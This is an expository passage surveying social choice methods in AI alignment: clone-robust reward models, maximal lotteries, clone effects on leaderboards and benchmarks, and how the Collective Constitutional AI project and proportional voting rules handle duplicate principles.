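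They call a method robust to near-clones if it meets the following condition for every set of answers and every tolerance δ above zero. There must be a distance ε such that, whenever someone adds an answer within ε of an existing one,

- no existing answer's score changes by more than δ, and
- the new answer's score is within δ of its neighbour's.

The condition assumes that the win rates in the data match those in the population. With too few comparisons, a near-copy provides new information about people's preferences, and the scores ought to change. Unlike Tideman's axiom, which protects only the result of the election, the condition protects every score.

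Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method is not robust. Their proof uses a population divided like the ten-voter cycle, with a, b and c in place of A, B and C. Everyone makes random errors, choosing their favourite over their second choice 91 per cent of the time and over their third choice 99 per cent of the time. The total win rates, which now include half a win for each answer against itself, are as follows.

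| Answers in the data | a | b | c | Copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 | – |
| With a copy of c | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

One copy is enough to put b ahead of a. The proof uses an exact copy, which developers could merge with the original before fitting the scores. Merging near-copies is less satisfactory because it requires a cut-off distance, and the scores could jump when an answer crossed it.

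### Weighting answers by the space around them

The remedy in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* is to give less weight to answers that have close neighbours. An answer's weight, w, is the share of the whole space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The new method minimises

−Σ w(x) · w(y) · p(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(x) · r(x)²

Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain answers at three of its corners. A fourth answer then appears close to the one at (1, 1).

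| Answer's position | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The new answer takes most of its neighbour's weight because it lies between that neighbour and most of the square. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original answer had alone.

Procaccia and his co-authors prove that this method is robust to near-clones. The proof changes the old data into the new data in three steps:

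1. Adjust the weights of the existing answers, treating the new answer and its neighbour as one. If the two are within ε of each other, no weight changes by more than a multiple of ε.
2. Split the neighbour's weight between the two answers, as if people valued them exactly alike. This changes no scores.
3. Replace the new answer's assumed win rates with its actual ones. These also differ by at most a multiple of ε, because people value nearby answers almost equally.

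The quantity being minimised curves upwards around its minimum, so a small change to it moves the scores only a little. The total change in any score is at most a fixed multiple of √ε, so it falls below any tolerance if the new answer is close enough.

The weighted method ranks answers by their average win rate, counting each opponent in proportion to its weight. In the earlier example, if a, b and c each have a third of the weight, a leads b by 0.57 to 0.53. Copies of c share c's third, so a stays ahead however many there are. When all answers have equal weight, the two methods produce the same ranking. The weighted method is therefore still a kind of Borda count, but it approximates the count that would result if the data covered the whole space evenly.

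### Descriptions of Paris

Procaccia and his co-authors also ran a small experiment in which OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini both wrote the answers and simulated the people judging them. The answers were short descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food. The judges were of three types, whose tastes formed the same cycle as in the proof.

| Share of judges | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
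|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

For each comparison, the experimenters drew two topics at random, had the model write a new description for each, and then had it choose between the descriptions while playing a randomly drawn type of judge. They collected 1,000 comparisons, then another 1,000 with "restaurants" added as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions related to food from a third to about half.

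They fitted small neural networks to the embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results over 20 runs. Under the standard method, descriptions of romance scored highest on average in the first dataset, and descriptions of art scored highest in the second. The theory predicts this change, since romance, art and food correspond to a, b and c. Under the weighted method, the average scores for the three topics were roughly the same in both datasets.

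The experiment shows that the effect can occur with real text, even when each description appears in only one comparison, which is fewer than the theory assumes. But the experimenters chose tastes that form a cycle and told the model which topic to write about. They acknowledge that answers to a plain request to describe Paris may not separate so neatly, and that their results do not show how common near-clones are in practice. The judges were also simulated, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

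### Who decides what counts as close?

The weighted method requires someone to choose an embedding, a measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. Halpern and colleagues, including all three people who devised the method, say that it shifts the burden from finding duplicates to specifying when two answers are close.

An embedding may place two answers close together even though people would value them very differently, such as "It is safe to take these medicines together" and "It is not safe to take these medicines together". The assumption that links value to distance then holds only with a huge multiple, and the theorem guarantees stability only for answers much closer together than these two. The two statements can still receive different scores, since each has its own comparisons, but the weighting makes them share their influence on the scores of other answers, as if they were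 two versions of one answer. A network that takes only the embeddings as input may also have difficulty telling them apart, whichever method its developers use.

The embedding can also make the opposite mistake and place two paraphrases far apart, so that each keeps a large weight. Someone who knows which embedding the developers use could manipulate the result by searching for such paraphrases.

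The choice of space can determine the winner even when there are no copies. Suppose that, with only the original answers a, b and c, c's region covers 60 per cent of the space and the other two cover 20 per cent each. The weighted win rates are then 0.58 for a and 0.60 for b, so b wins. Adding two copies of c had the same effect under the standard method. Whoever defines the space can therefore influence the result much as someone who pads the list of answers can, but this influence is harder to see.

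The Paris experiment first used a cube as its space, which the experimenters note may include many points that do not correspond to any reasonable answer. They repeated the analysis with a space closer to the actual descriptions, and romance again came first in both datasets. This suggests that the result does not depend heavily on the space's boundaries, but both versions used the same embedding, so the comparison does not test the effect of that choice.

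### What comparisons cannot reveal

Procaccia and his co-authors prove that when people differ, no method can always produce a reward model that recovers how much they value each answer on average, even with unlimited data.

The proof needs only two answers, a and b, and two populations. In the first, everyone values b at 0.69 points more than a, so a wins a third of the comparisons. In the second, half of the people value b at 6.9 points more than a and almost always choose it, while the other half value a at 0.69 points more than b and choose a two thirds of the time. Overall, a again wins a third of the comparisons, but b's average advantage is about 3.1 points instead of 0.69. Strengthening the preference of the half who favour b, with a tiny adjustment to the other half's, raises this average without limit and leaves the data unchanged. Because the data are the same, any method must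 give the answers the same scores in both cases, so its error in at least one of them can be arbitrarily large.

Asking each person for more than one comparison can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each is.

Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied how much average value a method may lose. They assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1, and use a number η to measure how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The loss is the average value of the best possible answer divided by the average value the method achieves. For large η, the standard method's worst loss is at least about η and may be as large as a multiple of η². Maximal lotteries never lose more than about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison per person can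 guarantee a smaller loss.

### Training towards a maximal lottery

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so it already works like a lottery over answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model to approximate a maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats in expected majority margin. Its example of the problem with the standard method is in effect the earlier five-voter example of teaming, with colours as the options.

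Maura-Rivero and his co-authors prove that developers can approximate maximal lotteries with an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback. It uses a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, rather than one that scores each answer separately. Developers train the language model to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival model. In practice the rivals are versions of the model itself, and a penalty limits how far training changes it. In controlled experiments by Maura-Rivero and his co-authors, this method followed the majority and coped with cycles and irrelevant options better than the standard method did.

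With the figures of 60, 60 and 70 per cent, a maximal lottery always picks option a, however many copies of c there are. In the noisy cycle from Procaccia's proof, it gives a and c probabilities of about 0.42 each and b about 0.15. Adding an exact copy of c would split c's 0.42 between the two copies and leave the probabilities of a and b unchanged.

But this protection does not extend to near-clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) measures how close two options are to being clones on the voters' ballots, and proves that any rule that follows the majority when there are two options cannot always provide this protection, however close to clones the options are. For example, suppose that of 101 voters, 50 rank x y z, 50 rank z x y, and one ranks x z y, so that only the last voter places z between x and y. If x is removed, z beats y by 51 to 50, but if y is removed, z loses to x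 by the same margin. If removing a near-clone never affected whether z won, z would have to both win and lose when all three options are available. With more voters, the share who separate x from y can be arbitrarily small.

A maximal lottery over y and z alone always picks z. When x joins them, it beats both and always wins, so z's probability falls from 1 to 0. The weighted method also follows the majority between two answers, so its top answer can change in such cases too. But its scores remain stable, so a sufficiently close near-clone can change the top answer only if the leading scores were almost equal.

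Stable scores are less valuable if later training exaggerates small differences between them. Halpern and colleagues explain that the more strongly developers optimise a model for high scores, the more probability it shifts to an answer with a slight lead. Like the Borda count, and unlike maximal lotteries, the weighted method can also reject a Condorcet winner.

### Leaderboards and benchmarks

Developers also use comparisons to rank whole models. On the public website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two language models, and the site calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. The options here are the language models themselves, and a company can enter several versions of one. Suppose a, b and c in the earlier example are language models, and people compare every pair equally often. Adding two more versions of c then puts b ahead of a, so a company that owned both b and c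 could gain the top place by entering those versions.

Halpern and colleagues mention that researchers have also applied maximal lotteries to AI evaluation. One could rate each model by its expected margin against a maximal lottery over all the models, and exact copies would not change these ratings. But the ratings may not reflect many of the comparisons. In the example, the lottery always picks a, so b and c are both rated −20 percentage points, although 70 per cent of people prefer b to c.

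Duplicates can also distort a benchmark, a set of tasks on which developers test their models. Suppose one model scores 80 on a maths task and 50 on a law task, while another scores 60 and 66. The first has the higher average, 65 to 63. If the benchmark adds two near-copies of the law task and each model repeats its law score on them, the second model leads by 64.5 to 57.5. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes weights under which similar tasks share some of their influence. The weights must treat tasks symmetrically, change continuously as tasks move, and be clone-proof. The paper gives a general way to construct such weights when the tasks are points in Euclidean space. As with answers, someone has to decide how to measure the distance between tasks.

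A company can also gain from several versions of a model without cloning in this sense. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena let companies test versions privately and publish only the best. In its simulations of up to 50 private versions, a family of models with a lower average rating can overtake a better family that enters only once.

Part of this gain is luck. Suppose ten versions are equally good, with a true rating of 1,200, and the random error in each measured rating has a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest measured rating among the ten will average about 1,215, and among 50 such versions about 1,222. If another company entered only one model, with a true rating of 1,210, that model would usually rank below the luckiest of the ten.

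Cloning, by contrast, changes how other models compare with each other, because the copies stay in the data as opponents. This effect persists however many comparisons people make. Private versions that a company withdraws need not affect the ratings of other companies' models, and the part of the company's gain that comes from luck shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. A clone-proof rating would therefore not prevent this gain. Testing the chosen version again on new comparisons would remove the luck, but not any real advantage from picking the best of several different models.

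## Stakeholders who choose principles for AI, and the rule for choosing them

Developers can also ask people which principles an AI system should follow, instead of asking them to compare its answers. A training method called Constitutional AI starts from a written list of principles. A language model judges which of two answers better fits a principle on the list, and developers train on many such judgements. Anthropic, which devised the method, calls the list a constitution, but Koray and Slinko use that word in a different sense. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list is itself produced by combining preferences. The principles are the options, and someone has to choose a rule for selecting them.

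### Where a voting rule could enter training

Standard training combines people's preferences without anyone openly choosing a rule for doing so. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want developers to make that choice explicit. They suggest several ways to do it:

- A jury ranks the answers to each prompt. A voting rule combines the rankings into one, and developers fit the reward model to the result.
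- A model predicts how each member of a representative group would rate any answer. A rule then combines the predicted ratings into a score, or picks a winning answer. This could even happen live, each time a user sends a prompt.
- The principles themselves act as voters. Each one ranks the answers, and a rule combines these rankings.

Conitzer and colleagues explain why they want independence of clones with the example of a group choosing where to eat. A Chinese restaurant has 52 per cent support and an Indian one has 48 per cent. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters divide equally between them, the Indian restaurant wins under plurality. Conitzer and colleagues ask only for independence of clones, which is Tideman's axiom, and not for composition consistency.

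A list of proposed principles can also contain clones, and if the principles act as voters, each copy adds a voter. Suppose honesty and privacy both favour answer x, while kindness favours y. Answer x wins by two votes to one. If the list states kindness in three ways, y wins by three to two. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method give the same results, because independence of clones covers copied options, not copied voters. The matching property for voters is false-name-proofness, which means nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Conitzer and colleagues mention it in connection with online voting.

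### How the public constitution treated duplicates

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways of involving the public in decisions about AI, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people can agree with, disagree with or skip one another's statements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

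People voted on each statement separately and could agree with every version of an idea they liked, so copies could not split the vote. But copies could still displace other ideas from the final list and give an idea extra weight in training. If training draws principles at random, an idea that appears in three of 60 principles guides 5 per cent of the judgements. If the three are merged, leaving 58 principles, the idea guides 1.7 per cent.

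The organisers reduced duplication at four points:

1. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own.
2. Moderators removed duplicates, along with statements that were hateful, nonsensical or irrelevant.
3. The organisers removed further duplicates from the 275 statements that were left.
4. They combined statements that expressed similar ideas.

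Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the original report on the project, gives two reasons for removing duplicates. First, Anthropic's own list had only 58 principles, and nobody knew how a much longer and more repetitive list would affect training. Second, because of how Polis selects statements to show, people might have submitted an idea without having seen similar ones, so keeping every version could have given that idea extra weight by accident. The report acknowledges that keeping duplicates would in one sense have preserved majority opinion better, and Anthropic was not sure it had made the right choice.

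The organisers selected statements by a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups by voting pattern, two in this case, and multiplies the shares of each group that agree with a statement. A statement that 90 per cent of each group supports scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A statement that nobody in one group supports scores 0, even if everybody in the other group supports it. The organisers accepted statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Because they counted ideas rather than statements, copies of a statement could not use up places.

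The method depends on someone deciding which statements express the same idea. Two people separately grouped the statements by idea and then resolved their disagreements. One principle combined three statements: that AI should not say racist or sexist things, that it should not encourage racism, and that it should not discriminate on race or sexual preference. Only the last mentions sexual preference, so someone who agreed with the other two did not necessarily endorse the whole principle. Tideman's definition would avoid such judgements, but it needs full rankings, and each participant voted on only a fraction of the statements.

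Anthropic's own list was more repetitive, and Huang and colleagues note that the word "harmless" appears in it six times. The model trained on the public's principles did as well in language and mathematics tests as the one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias in all nine social categories. But the organisers did not train a third model on the public's statements with the duplicates left in, so the experiment does not show how much the duplicates would have mattered.

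Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024) belongs to another line of work, in which AI helps a group deliberate. Halpern and colleagues mention it as an example of a mediator that can help people converge on a shared position. When a mediator of this kind uses a language model to write several drafts of a joint statement, some may be near-duplicates. Under plurality, similar drafts could split their supporters' votes. Schulze's method would prevent this for exact clones.

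### Ten places and one idea in ten wordings

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) object that the method behind the public constitution offers no formal guarantees and does not draw on established results about voting. They propose treating the task as multi-winner voting, in which a group fills a fixed number of places from a longer list of options. Tideman's axiom applies to elections with a single winner, so it does not determine how many places a clone set should get.

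Suppose 100 participants are choosing principles to fill ten places. Sixty of them support a single idea, which they have submitted in ten wordings. The other 40 all support the same ten principles, each expressing a different idea. If the places go to the options with the most support, the ten wordings fill all ten, because each has 60 votes and each of the other principles has 40.

A proportional rule gives each group places roughly in proportion to its size. One such rule, sequential proportional approval voting, fills the places one at a time. A ballot counts as one vote at first, half a vote once one of the options it supports has a place, a third after two, and so on. The majority wins the first place by 60 to 40. Its ballots are then worth 30 votes, so the minority wins the second place by 40 to 30. When all ten places are full, the majority has six and the minority four.

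| How the group fills the places | Places for the majority's one idea | Places for the minority's ten principles |
|---|---|---|
| By support, with all ten wordings | 10 | 0 |
| Proportionally, with all ten wordings | 6 | 4 |
| Either way, with the wordings merged | 1 | 9 |

The proportional rule protects the minority from the copies, but one idea still fills six places, which can hurt the majority itself. Suppose 55 of the 60 also support five other principles. Each of the ten wordings has slightly more support than any of these five, so the wordings fill all six of the majority's places. If the organisers merge the wordings before the vote, the majority gets six different principles and the minority still gets four.

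Merging duplicates works badly, however, for a majority with only one idea, which gets one of the ten places on the list while the minority gets the other nine. If every principle has equal weight in training, an idea that 60 per cent of people support then guides only a tenth of the judgements. Removing duplicates in this case distorts majority opinion, as Anthropic feared it might.

One remedy is to choose the principles first and their weights afterwards. Huang and colleagues mention that one could keep all the statements and sample them in training according to their scores, but copies would then add weight again. Uniform random dictatorship avoids this. If each participant assigned an equal share of the training to their favourite principle, the majority's idea would get 60 per cent of the training however many wordings it had.

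### Decisions at every stage of development

Bachmann and colleagues want stakeholders to decide other things besides principles. They use "stakeholders" to mean everyone a system affects, which can include the general public. They match decisions at different stages of development with different kinds of vote.

| Decision | Suggested kind of vote |
|---|---|
| Which criteria a system must meet before anyone may use it | Filling a fixed number of places |
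| How high to set each threshold | Taking a median, which limits the influence of extreme votes |
| What mix of data to train on | Dividing a total into shares |
| Which type of model to build | Choosing a single winner |
| Which principles the model should follow | Filling a fixed number of places |

Cloned options can affect several of these votes. For example, if a developer lists news articles as three types of data instead of one, news has three entries on the ballot.

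Bachmann and colleagues also treat the finished AI system as a voting rule. Given a prompt X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders, the system returns an answer Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ). In their example, a chatbot advises school students on what to study. The stakeholders are education authorities, parents' associations and eight educational institutions, each of which wants to be featured prominently.

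Researchers can then measure how often a system violates a condition on voting rules. One condition is that stakeholders never get a worse answer by stating their preferences. Researchers can check this by comparing the answers with and without each stakeholder's input. Bachmann and colleagues leave resistance to clones for future work, but researchers could measure it similarly. For a system that chooses between candidate answers, they could add a paraphrase of one candidate and count how often the choice changes in substance.

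Anonymity alone guarantees little, because a system that ignores all stakeholders treats them equally. Equal influence may also be unfair if the system affects some people much more than others. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight each group should have at each stage. Bachmann and colleagues think people should settle these procedural questions democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advice. Otherwise, developers could use technical arguments to override what people want. Bachmann and colleagues do not explain who would appoint the council or how it would vote. In their model, the developer is not a stakeholder because it ultimately chooses the function f.

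### Decisions that designers cannot hand over

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that AI designers cannot leave every decision to a vote. Before people can vote on how AI should behave, its designers must decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

Standing matters, for example, when a self-driving car learns how to drive from its passengers. The passengers may prefer to go fast, but people outside the car suffer the pollution and have no say. Copies would also be a problem here if AI systems had a vote, because anyone who copied them would create new voters, who could eventually outnumber all humans.

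People's views depend on how one asks, so the method of measurement matters. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future. The discount rates range from −6 per cent, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worth nothing. A car would learn different values from an environmentalist's fast driving than from her answers to a questionnaire.

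Aggregation includes both the choice of a voting rule and any division of voters into groups. Baum gives the example of electoral districts, whose boundaries can decide an election. Group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, is also sensitive to how voters are divided. Suppose 95 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B agree with statement s, while 80 per cent of A and 95 per cent of B agree with t. Both statements score 0.76. If the software splits A into two groups with the same rates of agreement, s scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.72 and t scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.61.

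A group can vote on its own procedure, but how it does so depends on the procedure it started with. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. A group can correct a flawed starting procedure this way, but the people excluded from voting must rely on those who can vote.

Seth Baum concludes that designers who rely on voting still have to defend these decisions, much as they would if they built in their own ethical view. K. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue similarly in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views only moves the moral decisions elsewhere, often to where they are hard to see.

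### What self-selection could add

Self-selection might be a partial reply to Baum. If designers have to choose a rule, they could at least choose one supported by the participants' own preferences. Self-selectivity appears to have no published application to AI, and Bachmann and colleagues do not mention it. In principle, a developer could use it to test a proposed rule, or could fix a list of admissible rules beforehand and use people's preferences to choose between them.

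The test needs only the participants' rankings of the options and a list of rival rules. In the 19-voter profile, for example, plurality chooses the runoff over itself. A developer who proposed plurality to such a group would have to explain why the group should keep it when a plurality vote would replace it with the runoff.

Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. Suppose 10 doctors and 40 patients must choose between policies x and y for a medical chatbot. All the doctors prefer x and all the patients prefer y. If each doctor has five votes and each patient has one, x wins by 50 to 40. If everyone has one vote, y wins by 40 to 10. Each group also prefers the rule that produces its preferred policy. When they vote on the rule, the counts are therefore the same, and each rule picks itself. So the test cannot settle how much weight each group should have, which is one of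 the questions Bachmann and colleagues want people to decide democratically.

The test also cannot show whether voters are missing. If only the doctors could vote, the rule would pick x and then pick itself unanimously. Self-selection takes the voters and their rankings as given, so it does not help answer Baum's questions about standing and measurement.

For votes like those on Polis, testing whether a rule chooses itself may not help a developer choose between rules. Suppose participants agree with a rule exactly when they agree with the statement it picks, so each rule gets the same score as its statement. If a rule calculates each statement's score only from the votes on that statement, and picks the statement with the highest score, then the rule must also have the highest score among the rules on the list.

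For example, suppose everyone in a group of 60 people agrees with statement p, and nobody in a group of 40 does. Statement q has the support of 24 people in the larger group and 32 in the smaller. A rule that counts total agreement picks p, by 60 to 56. Group-aware consensus picks q, which scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, while p scores 0. If the groups stay the same, each rule picks itself.

This does not contradict Koray's theorem, which applies to rankings. If participants instead chose between the two rules, and the 24 people who agree with both statements preferred q, the rule based on total agreement would lose by 56 votes to 36. (The other eight people agree with neither statement and might abstain.)

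If the developer publishes a list of admissible rules before anyone votes, and also fixes how the group will choose from it, the developer can't look afterwards for a rule that gives the result it wants. The list could also exclude rules vulnerable to clones. But the developer still writes the list, and can pad it with rules that usually give the same result. And under Koray and Slinko's conditions, the only rules certain to pass the self-selection test are dictatorships and constitutional anti-dictatorships. A process that treats participants equally would exclude both, so it may have to accept a rule that sometimes chooses another rule over itself.

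The test also fits poorly with a common reason for consulting people, that they should have a say in decisions that affect them. People who hold this view may care about the rule itself, as Houy objected. The developer could ask participants directly which rule they consider fair, but would then need a rule for counting their answers.

A developer could also let participants change the rule later, with a separate, higher threshold, as in Barbera and Jackson's constitutions. But that threshold would make it harder to remove a bad rule the developer chose at the start.
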